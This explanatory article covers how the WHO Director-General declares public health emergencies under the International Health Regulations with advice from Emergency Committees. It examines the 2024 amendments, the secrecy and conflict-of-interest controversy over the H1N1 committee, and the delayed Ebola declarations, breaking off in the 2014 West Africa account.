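# Expert committees and declaring officials in public health emergencies, and what carries over to AI

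## Who advises and who declares under the World Health Organization's rules?

A declaration of a public health emergency is a formal decision that a disease outbreak or other health threat calls for extraordinary measures. An official with the legal power to make that decision usually does so, and usually needs experts to judge how dangerous the threat is. Systems differ on who picks the experts, whether the official must wait for them, and what happens when they disagree. For outbreaks that may cross borders, the official is the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. The Director-General, whom WHO's member countries elect, convenes an Emergency Committee of experts for one event at a time. The committee gives its view, and the Director-General then determines whether an emergency exists.

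Both roles come from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the 2005 rules on how countries detect, report and respond to health events. Most treaties bind only the countries that ratify them, but these regulations, once adopted by the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member countries, bind every member that does not object by a deadline. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) gives the number of "States Parties" bound by the Regulations as 196, including all 194 WHO members, and Palestine became the 197th in December 2025. Under Article 2, countries are to control the international spread of disease while avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade, two aims that often conflict.

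### From a list of diseases to any event

The Health Assembly adopted the first version of the International Health Regulations in 1951, to merge a set of older sanitary conventions, and gave the regulations their present name in 1969. According to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), from the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's arm in the Americas, the 1969 text covered six diseases, and later amendments reduced these to cholera, yellow fever and plague. Governments did not have to report outbreaks of other diseases to WHO. In 1995 the Assembly asked for a thorough revision because travel and trade were growing and new diseases kept appearing, but the revision was still unfinished in 2003.

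Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a new coronavirus, emerged in southern China in late 2002. It infected about 8,100 people that doctors knew of and killed 774 before health authorities stopped it in July 2003. China first reported the outbreak to WHO in February 2003, about three months after the earliest cases. Even then, the old Regulations did not require it to report, because they did not list SARS. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's Director-General, issued global alerts and advised travellers to stay away from affected cities, but no rule set out when she could do this or whom she should consult first.

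In Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), Reza Khabook, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Cologne, points to the same two gaps: a list of named diseases that was useless against a new one, and no clear legal mechanism for coordinated action. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024) also traces the 2005 revision to SARS, and adds that COVID-19 exposed deficits already apparent in 2003. Because the revision was requested in 1995, it is probably fairer to credit SARS with finishing it than with starting it.

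The 2005 text no longer limits the rules to listed diseases. It covers any disease "irrespective of origin or source", so it can apply to a chemical leak or a contaminated food shipment as well as a virus. WHO may also act on information from sources other than the government concerned. Under that rule, it would have had the right to follow up press reports and doctors' emails in 2003. The new rules also created a formal alarm and a procedure for sounding it.

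The Regulations don't explain why one official declares an emergency while a committee advises, but their other provisions suggest some likely reasons. Several steps have deadlines of 24 or 48 hours, which a full-time official can meet more easily than a panel of scientists with other jobs. The Director-General also has to talk in confidence with the affected country's government and handle information that governments have shared privately. The decision is only partly scientific, because it must take into account the harm that a declaration does to travel and trade. Governments elect the Director-General and can hold him to account at the Assembly, whereas the experts serve in a personal capacity and aren't accountable to anyone in particular.

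The committee helps the Director-General defend an emergency declaration, because a government that resents the declaration has to argue with independent specialists as well as with an international civil servant. This defense is weaker because the Director-General controls nearly everything about the committee.

### What counts as an emergency

Article 1 defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as "an extraordinary event" that the Director-General determines, under the Regulations' procedure, to meet two further conditions. The event must constitute a "public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease", and it must "potentially require a coordinated international response".

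"Extraordinary" is the least definite of them, because the Regulations do not define the word or set a threshold for cases, deaths, fatality rate or speed of growth. A disease can be extraordinary because it is new, is behaving in a new way, or has appeared where it is not normally found. A high death toll is not enough on its own, since seasonal influenza kills a great many people every winter without being extraordinary in any of these senses.

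The condition about other countries requires a "public health risk", which Article 1 defines as a likelihood that an event will harm the health of populations, so the Director-General need not wait for the first exported case. But the risk must come from the spread of disease. An earthquake that wrecks a country's hospitals and sends refugees over the border does not meet the condition unless it also creates a risk of disease spreading to other countries.

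The word "potentially" weakens the last condition, so it is enough that coordination may be needed. An outbreak that the affected country can plainly handle with its own laboratories and staff would not meet the condition, even if the first week was alarming. Each condition leaves room for judgment. Khabook regards this breadth as deliberate, so that WHO would keep a wide view of emerging threats and governments would report early.

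### From a first report to a decision

The procedure starts inside the affected country. Annex 1 obliges each State Party to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. For the assessment its officials use a flow chart in Annex 2, known as the decision instrument, which puts four questions to them:

- whether the impact on public health is serious;
- whether the event is unusual or unexpected;
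- whether there is a significant risk of international spread;
- whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

A country that answers yes to at least two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or human influenza from a new subtype, without going through the questions.

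Notifying WHO is a much smaller step than declaring an emergency. If a strange and deadly illness breaks out in one valley and clearly does not pass between people, the government must report it because it is serious and unexpected. But it cannot be a PHEIC unless it can reach another country in some other way.

If a country stays silent, WHO may use other sources. It must then ask the government for verification, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. WHO must also offer to help with the assessment. If the government declined, the 2005 text allowed WHO to share what it knew with other countries. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO "should" do so where the size of the risk justifies it. When a government does notify WHO, WHO can ordinarily pass on in confidence what other countries need to protect themselves. It may not make the information generally available to them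 until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or the determination of a PHEIC. Determining a PHEIC therefore allows WHO to release information as well as raising the alarm.

When the Director-General thinks, on the information so far, that a PHEIC is under way, he must consult the country where the event is occurring about this "preliminary determination". If the government agrees, Article 12(2) applies and the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee for its views on temporary recommendations, the non-binding advice to countries that goes with a PHEIC. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, Article 12(3) requires the Article 49 procedure. The committee meets, gives the government a chance to speak, and sends its own views to the Director-General, who makes "the final determination".

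The affected country cannot veto a declaration. If it refuses to agree, it gains only a committee meeting, which it has no right to postpone while it prepares its case.

In deciding, the Director-General must consider the five matters in Article 12(4):

- (a) the information from the affected country;
- (b) the decision instrument in Annex 2;
- (c) the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- (d) scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information;
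- (e) an assessment of three risks: to human health, of international spread, and of interference with international traffic.

The list does not rank or weight its items. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice but may decide against it.

Almost all the deadlines apply to governments, which have 48 hours to assess an event, 24 to notify WHO, 24 to answer WHO, and 48 to agree or disagree with the Director-General's preliminary view. No article limits how long the Director-General may take to form that view or convene a committee, or how long the committee may take.

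### Must the committee speak first?

Several later disputes arise from a mismatch between two paragraphs of Article 12. When the Director-General and the country agree that an emergency exists, paragraph 2 has the committee advise only on what countries should do. Yet paragraph 4 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in determining whether an emergency exists, and it makes no exception for agreed cases.

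If a health ministry agrees on a Monday that its outbreak is a PHEIC, may the Director-General declare it that evening and convene the experts on Wednesday?

The argument that the Director-General can declare an emergency without the committee's view when the affected state agrees rests on the contrast between paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 12. A disputed case goes through Article 49 for a determination, while an agreed one goes to the committee for recommendations. There would be little point in having two routes if the committee had to rule on the existence of the emergency every time. Article 48 also supports this reading, since the committee gives its views "at the request of the Director-General", which suggests that he need not wait for views he has not requested. Under Article 15, temporary recommendations also follow a determination that has already been made.

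The case for "no" starts from the word "preliminary". If the country agrees only to a preliminary determination, a final one must come later, and the Regulations mention a final determination in Article 49, after the committee's views have gone to the Director-General. Also, no one can consider advice that does not yet exist, so the permissive reading works only if item (c) means any advice there happens to be.

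The permissive reading seems to fit the wording slightly better. Khabook, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, follows it when describing the route used when the country agrees that there is an emergency, where the committee's views concern the recommendations. But he also stresses that the determination is "not a unilateral act", because the country must be consulted first. The question had little practical importance until 17 May 2026, because successive Directors-General had convened a committee before every declaration. On that date, the Director-General declared an Ebola epidemic an emergency before any committee had met.

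In 2024, negotiators amended this paragraph of the rules to refer to the country where an event "is occurring" instead of the country where it "arises", but they did not change how the paragraph's parts are connected. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) sets out the old and new wording together.

The rules are clearer about ending an emergency. To end a PHEIC, the Director-General must consult the affected countries, consider the committee's advice along with the evidence, and follow the Article 49 procedure, even when those countries agree that the emergency is over. So the permissive reading, which lets a Director-General declare an emergency without hearing from the committee, does not extend to ending one.

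### How the Director-General forms a committee

For each event, the Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing list, the IHR Expert Roster, or from WHO's other expert panels. He picks them for the expertise the event requires and with regard to a fair spread across regions, so a committee on Ebola and a committee on polio have different members. He also appoints the people on the roster, including one at the request of each State Party and, where appropriate, some whom intergovernmental organisations propose. He decides how long committee members serve and may add technical experts to advise the committee.

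The committee's members "should" include at least one expert nominated by the affected country or countries. The 2005 wording referred to a single State Party, and the new wording fits outbreaks that are in several countries at once. "Should" makes this an expectation, so a missing nominee would probably not invalidate a meeting. The seat is the third way for the country to be heard, after the consultation with the Director-General and the right to address the committee. Someone from the affected country knows its hospitals and politics, which helps the other members, but may find it hard to vote for a label that will drive away tourists and reduce some of the country's exports.

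Under WHO's general rules for expert panels, members serve as individual experts, may not take instructions from a government, and must disclose any potential conflict of interest. At the start of a meeting, WHO staff remind members of these duties and ask them to declare any conflicts, and the published statement usually records the result. In 2024, a new paragraph in Article 48 of the IHR made explicit that these rules govern the Emergency Committee.

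The Director-General also provides the agenda, information about the event and a draft of any recommendations he is considering. In practice, WHO's staff, the Secretariat, prepare all of this. The committee elects its chair and can meet by video or electronic correspondence. Since 2009 it has mostly met remotely.

Article 49 does not specify how the members reach a view, and sets no quorum or voting rule. The omission looks deliberate, because the Regulations do have a voting rule for their other expert body, the Review Committee, which advises on how the Regulations themselves are working and decides by a majority of those present and voting. An Emergency Committee normally seeks consensus. If the members do not reach one, the chair reports the balance of opinion, as happened over COVID-19 in January 2020 and mpox in July 2022. Because the advice is not binding, a split does not legally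 prevent the Director-General from making a decision, but it does leave the Director-General more exposed to criticism.

After each meeting the committee prepares a "brief summary report". The Director-General must send all States Parties his determination and any temporary recommendations, and must then make them public. The 2005 text required him to attach the committee's views. The amended text also requires him to include the committee's composition and the evidence behind the recommendations, so publishing members' names is no longer at his discretion. He still does not have to publish minutes, the Secretariat's briefing papers or the positions of individual members.

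One person, the Director-General, appoints the roster, chooses the committee from it, decides whether and when it meets, writes its agenda, supplies its evidence, and then accepts or rejects its conclusion. The safeguards are the elected chair, the published summary and, since the amendments, the published names of members. WHO describes its role modestly, as determining whether an event is a PHEIC "with advice from external experts".

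### What the recommendations are and when they lapse

Once a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which can concern people, luggage, cargo, ships, aircraft and goods. The options in Article 18 range from no specific measures to refusal of entry, and include vaccination, quarantine and checks of travel history. The Director-General must first consider the views of the countries directly concerned, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and whether a reasonably available alternative would give the same protection with less intrusion on people and less disruption of traffic. The 2024 amendments added the availability of medicines, vaccines and other health products to these considerations.

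Countries may ignore WHO's recommendations, or go beyond them if they have scientific grounds. If a country's additional measures significantly interfere with international traffic, which generally means delaying travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must also give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot force it to.

Temporary recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General may change them or extend them for up to three months at a time, so in a long emergency the committee meets again about every three months. Under Article 15, temporary recommendations cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is determined. Longer-lasting risks are meant to be covered by "standing recommendations", which the Director-General issues after hearing the Review Committee.

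Only the advice expires. The emergency itself has no time limit and lasts until the Director-General ends it.

Polio is the longest-running PHEIC, at more than twelve years, compared with a little over three for COVID-19. On 5 May 2014 the Director-General declared the international spread of poliovirus a PHEIC and asked the committee to reassess it every three months. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, the committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026 and the Director-General again extended the temporary recommendations.

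Temporary recommendations may not continue past the second World Health Assembly after an emergency is determined, which for polio was the Assembly of May 2015. The later extensions are therefore lawful only if WHO may treat each revised set of recommendations as new, which would leave the limit with little effect. The rules also require an emergency to be extraordinary, and an event in its thirteenth year is hard to call extraordinary in the everyday sense. The best defence of the term is that governments have committed themselves to eradicating polio, and against that goal any export of the virus to a polio-free country is out of the ordinary. That may well be right about polio, but it means that whether an event is extraordinary can depend on governments' goals as well as on the disease.

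### The text in force since September 2025

Dissatisfaction with the handling of COVID-19 led to the first substantial revision of the International Health Regulations since 2005. The United States proposed a package of amendments in January 2022, and governments followed with more than 300 proposals, some of them far-reaching. The World Health Assembly adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

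The main novelty for declarations is a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four more conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding, or is at high risk of exceeding, what health systems in those countries can cope with;
- it is causing, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption;
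- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that draws in whole governments and societies.

An event must meet every condition to count as a pandemic emergency, because the conditions are joined by "and". The repeated phrase "high risk" makes the definition easier to meet, since the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. Only communicable diseases qualify, so a radiation accident could be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

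The procedure is the same for both levels. A new paragraph, 12(4 bis), requires a Director-General who has determined that an event is a PHEIC to determine whether it is also a pandemic emergency, considering the same five matters. The committee may now advise on that question and on when the higher alert should end. Negotiators rejected a proposal for an alert level below the PHEIC. In its resolution adopting the package, reproduced in WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the Assembly also asked WHO to develop, in consultation with member countries, a risk-assessment approach to inform these determinations. The request suggests that the Assembly doubted whether a Director-General or a committee could tell from the definitions alone if an event meets them.

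Eleven countries rejected the new text. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because their constitutions require parliament to approve new international obligations first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once it has. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to object on political grounds, mostly to what they see as intrusion on national sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, like the Netherlands, had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the waiting period for later ones, so the new text was not due to bind them until 19 September 2026.

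WHO's slide set *Update from the World Health Organization* lists the amended Regulations as in force for 184 of 197 States Parties. Fourteen exceptions would leave 183, so one of the eleven may already have withdrawn its rejection when WHO made the count. The remaining countries are still bound by older versions, and all of them remain under the ordinary PHEIC rules. But it is unclear what a pandemic emergency declared by the Director-General would mean in law for the United States and the other countries that have refused to recognise that level of alert.

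### Every event put to a committee

Directors-General put eleven events to an Emergency Committee between 2009 and 2024, and the Ebola epidemic of 2026 was the twelfth. Nine of the twelve became PHEICs. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), the yellow fever outbreak of 2016 and a short Ebola outbreak in 2018. For each decision, the table gives the date the Director-General announced it.

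| Event | Committee's advice | Director-General's decision | End of the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009: an emergency | PHEIC, 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| MERS | Ten meetings, July 2013 to September 2015: never advised a declaration | Not declared | – |
| Polio | 28–29 April 2014: an emergency | PHEIC, 5 May 2014 | Still in force at the review of May 2026 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6–7 August 2014: an emergency | PHEIC, 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
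| Microcephaly and nerve disorders during the Zika epidemic | 1 February 2016: an emergency | PHEIC, 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Yellow fever, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 19 May and 31 August 2016: not an emergency | Not declared | – |
| Ebola, Équateur province, DRC | 18 May 2018: not an emergency | Not declared | – |
| Ebola, North Kivu and Ituri, DRC | 17 October 2018, 12 April and 14 June 2019: not an emergency; 17 July 2019: an emergency | PHEIC, 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
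| COVID-19 | 22–23 January 2020: divided; 30 January 2020: an emergency | PHEIC, 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, worldwide outbreak | 23 June 2022: not an emergency; 21 July 2022: divided | PHEIC, 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, upsurge in Africa | 14 August 2024: an emergency | PHEIC, 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | No meeting before the decision | PHEIC, 17 May 2026 | Still in force in early July 2026 |

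## What did keeping the committee's members secret do to trust in the H1N1 declaration?

The first Emergency Committee met on 25 April 2009 to discuss H1N1, a new influenza virus spreading in Mexico and the United States. WHO kept nearly all the members' names secret until 10 August 2010, the day the emergency ended. By then journalists and European parliamentarians were asking whether drug companies had influenced the committee, and WHO could not answer them fully without saying who was on it. The dispute had other causes, so it is hard to tell how much damage secrecy did, but it probably made a weak accusation much harder to rebut.

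### One committee, two scales

The fullest account of these months is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a Review Committee of outside experts chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. At the Emergency Committee's first meeting, held by teleconference, officials from Mexico and the United States described a virus that spread between people easily enough to cause outbreaks rather than isolated cases. The members agreed that this was a PHEIC but advised leaving the "pandemic phase" at 3 until they knew more about the virus and the illness it caused. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, followed both recommendations that day, one day before the United States declared a public health emergency under its own law.

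The committee advised on two separate questions, whether there was a PHEIC and which pandemic phase applied. A PHEIC is a legal status under the Regulations that either exists or does not. The pandemic phases came from WHO's guidance on preparing for influenza, first issued in 1999, which governments used in their own planning. They ran from 1 to 6, and the higher ones measured how far a new virus had spread. Under the 2009 edition, phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant that the virus was also causing them in another region. The Regulations do not mention phases, so they did not require Chan to consult the committee before changing one, but she did so anyway.

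| Date | Whom the Director-General consulted | PHEIC | Influenza phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Full committee | Declared | Stayed at 3 |
| 27 April 2009 | Full committee | In force | Raised to 4 |
| 29 April 2009 | Chair, vice-chair and rapporteur only | In force | Raised to 5 |
| 5 June 2009 | Full committee, on severity | In force | Stayed at 5 |
| 11 June 2009 | Full committee, which was unanimous | In force | Raised to 6 |
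| September 2009 to June 2010 | Full committee, four times, once by email | In force | Stayed at 6 |
| 10 August 2010 | Full committee | Ended | Phase 6 ended |

Chan consulted the full committee on every phase move except the one to phase 5. Before that move, her call with the three officers replaced a scheduled committee meeting, and they agreed that the other members should be told before the public announcement. Fineberg's committee criticised the call because it came at a critical point and left out most of the experts.

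WHO took another six weeks to declare phase 6. By 18 May, it had counted 129 confirmed cases in Japan and more than 100 each in Spain and the United Kingdom, all outside the region where the outbreak began. But at the World Health Assembly that month, several governments pleaded with WHO not to move to phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission outside that region. John Mackenzie, the Australian virologist who chaired the Emergency Committee, later told the Review Committee that the move had a number of ramifications and that members wanted to be "absolutely certain" before making it.

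WHO declared a pandemic, phase 6, on 11 June 2009. This was 47 days after the PHEIC, but many people remember it as the moment WHO declared the emergency. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) marked the "first anniversary of the official declaration", meaning the pandemic declaration. Most of the anger over H1N1 was about the phase, which had no basis in the Regulations.

### Did WHO drop severity from the definition?

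On 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Later that day, WHO staff removed the phrase without noting the change. Critics concluded that WHO had loosened its definition so that a mild virus could qualify. WHO said the old wording described a feared pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, and that its criteria for a pandemic concerned spread.

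Fineberg's committee compared three editions of the guidance. In the 1999 edition, WHO wrote that it would declare a pandemic when a new virus had caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, and disease patterns indicated that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. In the 2005 edition, WHO treated severity as one of several factors that might help to distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5, but based phase 6 on transmission. In the 2009 edition, it based the phases on spread and promised to assess severity separately. Fineberg's committee concluded that WHO could reasonably say it had not changed its definition of a pandemic, because no edition had explicitly made severity a requirement.

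That seems a little generous to WHO. The 1999 sentence reads like a list of conditions that includes serious illness. But that condition was gone by 2005, four years before H1N1 appeared, and the 2009 text came out of consultations held in 2008. The critics had a point that severity once counted, but the documents do not support the claim that WHO removed it to suit H1N1. Unluckily for WHO, it posted the new edition on 25 April 2009, the day of the committee's first meeting.

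A separate measure of severity might have calmed the argument, but WHO did not have a good one. Before the pandemic it had rejected a fixed index because health systems and populations differ too much between countries, and had chosen three broad grades instead. On 11 June Chan called the pandemic "moderate", meaning that most people recovered without medical care. WHO had not defined the word in numbers, and it used such terms for both individual illness and the pandemic as a whole.

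WHO may also not have exaggerated the danger, given what was known then. A study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico by 1 June 2009 found that 58 had become critically ill, and 41 per cent of those had died. The virus was disproportionately affecting young people. Countries had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be.

### How a technical grade released money

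A vaccine against a new influenza virus takes months to make, and factories cannot supply every country at once. Some governments had therefore reserved vaccine before the pandemic by signing advance-purchase agreements with manufacturers. Under some of these agreements, the order took effect when WHO declared phase 6. An outside trigger appeals to both parties because neither has to argue about whether a pandemic has begun.

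Phase 6 measured how far the virus had spread, but the value of a vaccine order depends mostly on how dangerous the disease is. A government could be committed to buying vaccine against a virus that turned out to be mild for most people. The first doses arrived about five months after governments placed their orders. By the time supplies were plentiful, public interest had waned in some countries, and trials had shown that one dose was usually enough rather than the planned two. Some countries had stock they could not use, while many poorer populations had little or no vaccine.

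Some members of the Emergency Committee told the Review Committee that they had to reach epidemiological conclusions that had political and financial consequences, and suggested putting scientific and policy advisers in separate groups in future. The advice of a largely anonymous committee could trigger vaccine orders, so it was reasonable to ask who the members were and who paid them, whether or not anything improper had happened.

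### Why WHO withheld the names

WHO normally kept the members of its expert committees anonymous until their work was done. The delay hardly matters for a one-day consultation, but the H1N1 committee served for more than fifteen months.

WHO also argued that secrecy protected members from undue pressure during the outbreak, as Health24's *H1N1 advisors linked to industry* reported when the names came out. From his work with WHO on SARS, Mackenzie expected drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and worried governments to put pressure on the members, and he thought anonymity "absolutely essential". When Chan faced calls for the names in June 2010, she said they would stay confidential until the pandemic was over, according to KFF, the American health policy organisation.

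Anonymity could also have let members change their minds without public embarrassment. But WHO could have published their names and still given them much of the same protection by keeping their discussions confidential.

### What the BMJ and the Council of Europe found

Criticism of WHO's handling of the pandemic first appeared in the press in July 2009. One charge was that WHO had hurried to phase 6 to benefit drug companies. WHO first responded to this charge almost five months later, on 3 December, with a note on its website about how it guarded against conflicts of interest. By then reporters were also asking about the committee members' interests.

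In June 2010 the BMJ published *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), the result of a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London. It mostly examined guidance that WHO had issued years before H1N1. WHO had prepared its 1999 pandemic plan with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza, which was funded entirely by Roche and other makers of influenza drugs. Fred Hayden, who wrote the 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs, confirmed that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Roche made oseltamivir (Tamiflu), one of the drugs that governments later stockpiled. Arnold Monto, who wrote the annex on vaccines, had declared payments from Roche and GlaxoSmithKline in other publications, but WHO's document contained no statement of his interests.

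Cohen and Carter established that experts involved in WHO's guidance had industry ties that WHO had not disclosed to its readers, but they did not show that any payment had changed a recommendation. Hayden told them that experts had filled in declarations of interest for the 2002 meeting behind the guidance, but WHO would not say what had been declared or what it had done about it. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, a BMJ editorial published with the investigation, noted that most of these experts were open about their industry ties elsewhere. The two reporters could do little more about the Emergency Committee than ask why its membership was secret.

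*WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) quotes a letter in which Chan replied that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decision-making. But outsiders could not check this, because she would not name the people whose advice she was asking them to trust.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members then came from the national parliaments of 47 countries, debated the H1N1 response on 24 June 2010. Its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), criticised "grave shortcomings" in transparency, the waste of public money and unjustified fears about health risks. The Assembly regretted that WHO would not publish the committee members' names and interests. It demanded that public health bodies publish declarations of interest "without exception" and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive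 decisions.

The Assembly's claim about industry was narrower than its tone suggests. It said that the lack of transparency had "generated concerns" about possible influence, not that influence had occurred. Its other main claim, that there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overestimated the pandemic's seriousness at the outset, is harder to reconcile with WHO's statements in 2009. On 11 May that year, WHO wrote that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people".

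### What the list contained

When WHO finally published the names, five of the fifteen members and the committee's one adviser had declared interests. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* gives the details:

- Monto, the author of the 2004 vaccine annex, had consulted for five drug companies, for less than US$10,000 in each case, and his university unit had received a grant from Sanofi Pasteur for a vaccine trial.
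- Nancy Cox, John Wood and Maria Zambon worked at public laboratories that received money from vaccine manufacturers or their trade federation.
- Claude Thibeault was a medical adviser to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body.
- Neil Ferguson, the adviser, had consulted for three drug companies until 2007, earning under US$7,000 that year.

WHO had judged that none of these interests justified excluding anyone, and had disclosed them to the other members. Thibeault's interest attracted less attention than the money from drug companies, even though the committee was advising on whether countries should restrict travel.

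Four of the fifteen members had links to vaccine makers, which is significant but unsurprising in a field where companies fund much of the research. If WHO had published the list in April 2009, critics would still have attacked it, but they would have been arguing about modest sums and named laboratories, and WHO could have defended each appointment. Flynn welcomed the list's eventual publication, according to The Pharma Letter's *As WHO Swine Flu advisors are revealed, PACE rapporteur renews call* (2010), but it came two months after the BMJ's article, too late to shape the first year of coverage.

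### The Fineberg review

The Review Committee reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of malfeasance, and none that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It had access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed drug companies and critics, including Flynn and the BMJ's editor. It also argued that the critics had the timing backwards, because WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

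The review was not fully independent of the people under review. Chan had proposed it, and under the Regulations the Director-General appoints a Review Committee. Two people who had sat on the Emergency Committee, Mackenzie and Anthony Evans, also sat on the Review Committee until they resigned during its work. Interviews were also unlikely to uncover influence that the people concerned wished to hide. The argument from timing is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's candour. Of the nine participants in the Emergency Committee who answered the reviewers' questions, some thought phase 6 had come too late and none thought it had come too early, which does not fit a plot to trigger contracts quickly.

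The reviewers agreed with the critics about secrecy and concluded that WHO should have published the members' names from the start. They accepted that WHO had meant to protect the members, but found that anonymity "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". They also criticised WHO for dealing too slowly with potential conflicts of interest and for failing to admit its mistakes, such as the unexplained change to its website. They thought this had made it harder for WHO to refute the false charges.

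Five of the nine participants favoured publishing the names, and four, including Mackenzie, did not. None had noticed any pressure from third parties. Anonymity may have prevented it, or there may have been little pressure anyway, and nine answers are not enough to tell which. Anonymity did not stop governments from trying to influence the outcome, since they could put their case to WHO directly, as they did at the Assembly in May 2009. It mostly protected members from companies and the press. That may have had some value, but there is much better evidence that anonymity invited suspicion than that it prevented interference.

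### What changed afterwards

The Review Committee recommended that WHO publish the identity, background and relevant relationships of Emergency Committee members when it proposed to appoint them, and let the public comment during a probationary period. It also recommended that WHO set clear standards for disqualifying people and for making exceptions, appoint an ethics officer, and invite every member to all major deliberations. The discussions themselves would remain confidential so that the Director-General could hear candid advice. The Review Committee called the pandemic phases needlessly complex and suggested reducing them to three. It also wanted WHO to measure the severity of every influenza epidemic so that a method would be ready for the next pandemic.

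According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the World Health Assembly urged member countries to support all fifteen of the review's recommendations. WHO did not follow every one exactly. Its 2013 interim guidance has four phases, which it separates from each country's decisions about its own response. In 2017 WHO published a method for assessing the severity of influenza.

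Starting with the MERS committee in 2013, WHO published members' names while a committee was still at work, but the Regulations did not require this until the 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025. The Regulations still do not provide for public comment on the members. A comment period would be awkward for a committee that may have to meet within 48 hours, though the probationary period was meant to avoid this problem by letting members start work while the public looked into their backgrounds.

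## Did the committee delay the Ebola declarations of 2014 and 2019?

After H1N1, critics accused WHO of declaring an emergency too readily. They accused it of waiting too long over Ebola, first in West Africa in 2014 and then in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019. Ebola spreads through blood and other body fluids, and it had killed about two-thirds of known cases in earlier outbreaks. The Director-General declared a PHEIC for West Africa after nearly 1,000 people had died, and for Congo after more than 1,400 had died. The Emergency Committee could hardly have caused the delay in West Africa, because it first met two days before the declaration. By the time of the Congo declaration, it had met four times about that outbreak and advised against a declaration at three of those meetings.

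### West Africa: 134 days without a meeting

On 22 March 2014 a laboratory in Lyon confirmed Ebola in blood samples from Guinea, and WHO announced the outbreak the next day. Guinea's health ministry formally notified WHO on 25 March, reporting 86 suspected cases and 60 deaths. A memo that reached WHO's Africa director the same day warned that Ebola had never appeared in Guinea before, that health workers were dying, and that infections had already been reported in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Associated Press (AP) obtained this memo and many later emails and reported on them in March 2015. CBS News carried a long version of the AP report under the title *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

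More warnings followed in April. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola specialist in WHO's Africa office, wrote to headquarters in Geneva that many staff at a hospital in Conakry, Guinea's capital, had been exposed to the virus, and called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg". Pierre Formenty, whom WHO had sent to Conakry, found patients with no known link to any other case, which meant that some cases were going undetected. In public that month, WHO's spokesman said the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

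By mid-April, WHO was coordinating some 65 foreign specialists in Guinea, and on 17 April it raised the outbreak to grade 2 on its internal emergency scale, according to Honigsbaum's *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (2017). WHO uses this scale to allocate its own staff and money, and can change a grade without convening an Emergency Committee. Grade 2 means "moderate public health consequences", so the move strengthened WHO's support without alarming Guinea's trading partners.

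Then the number of recorded cases fell. By the end of May Liberia had reported no new cases for seven weeks, and several aid organisations had moved their staff to other countries. Honigsbaum thinks the fall was almost certainly misleading, because rumours and distrust of foreign medical teams were keeping sick people away from treatment centres. In June the number of patients in Sierra Leone and Liberia began to rise.

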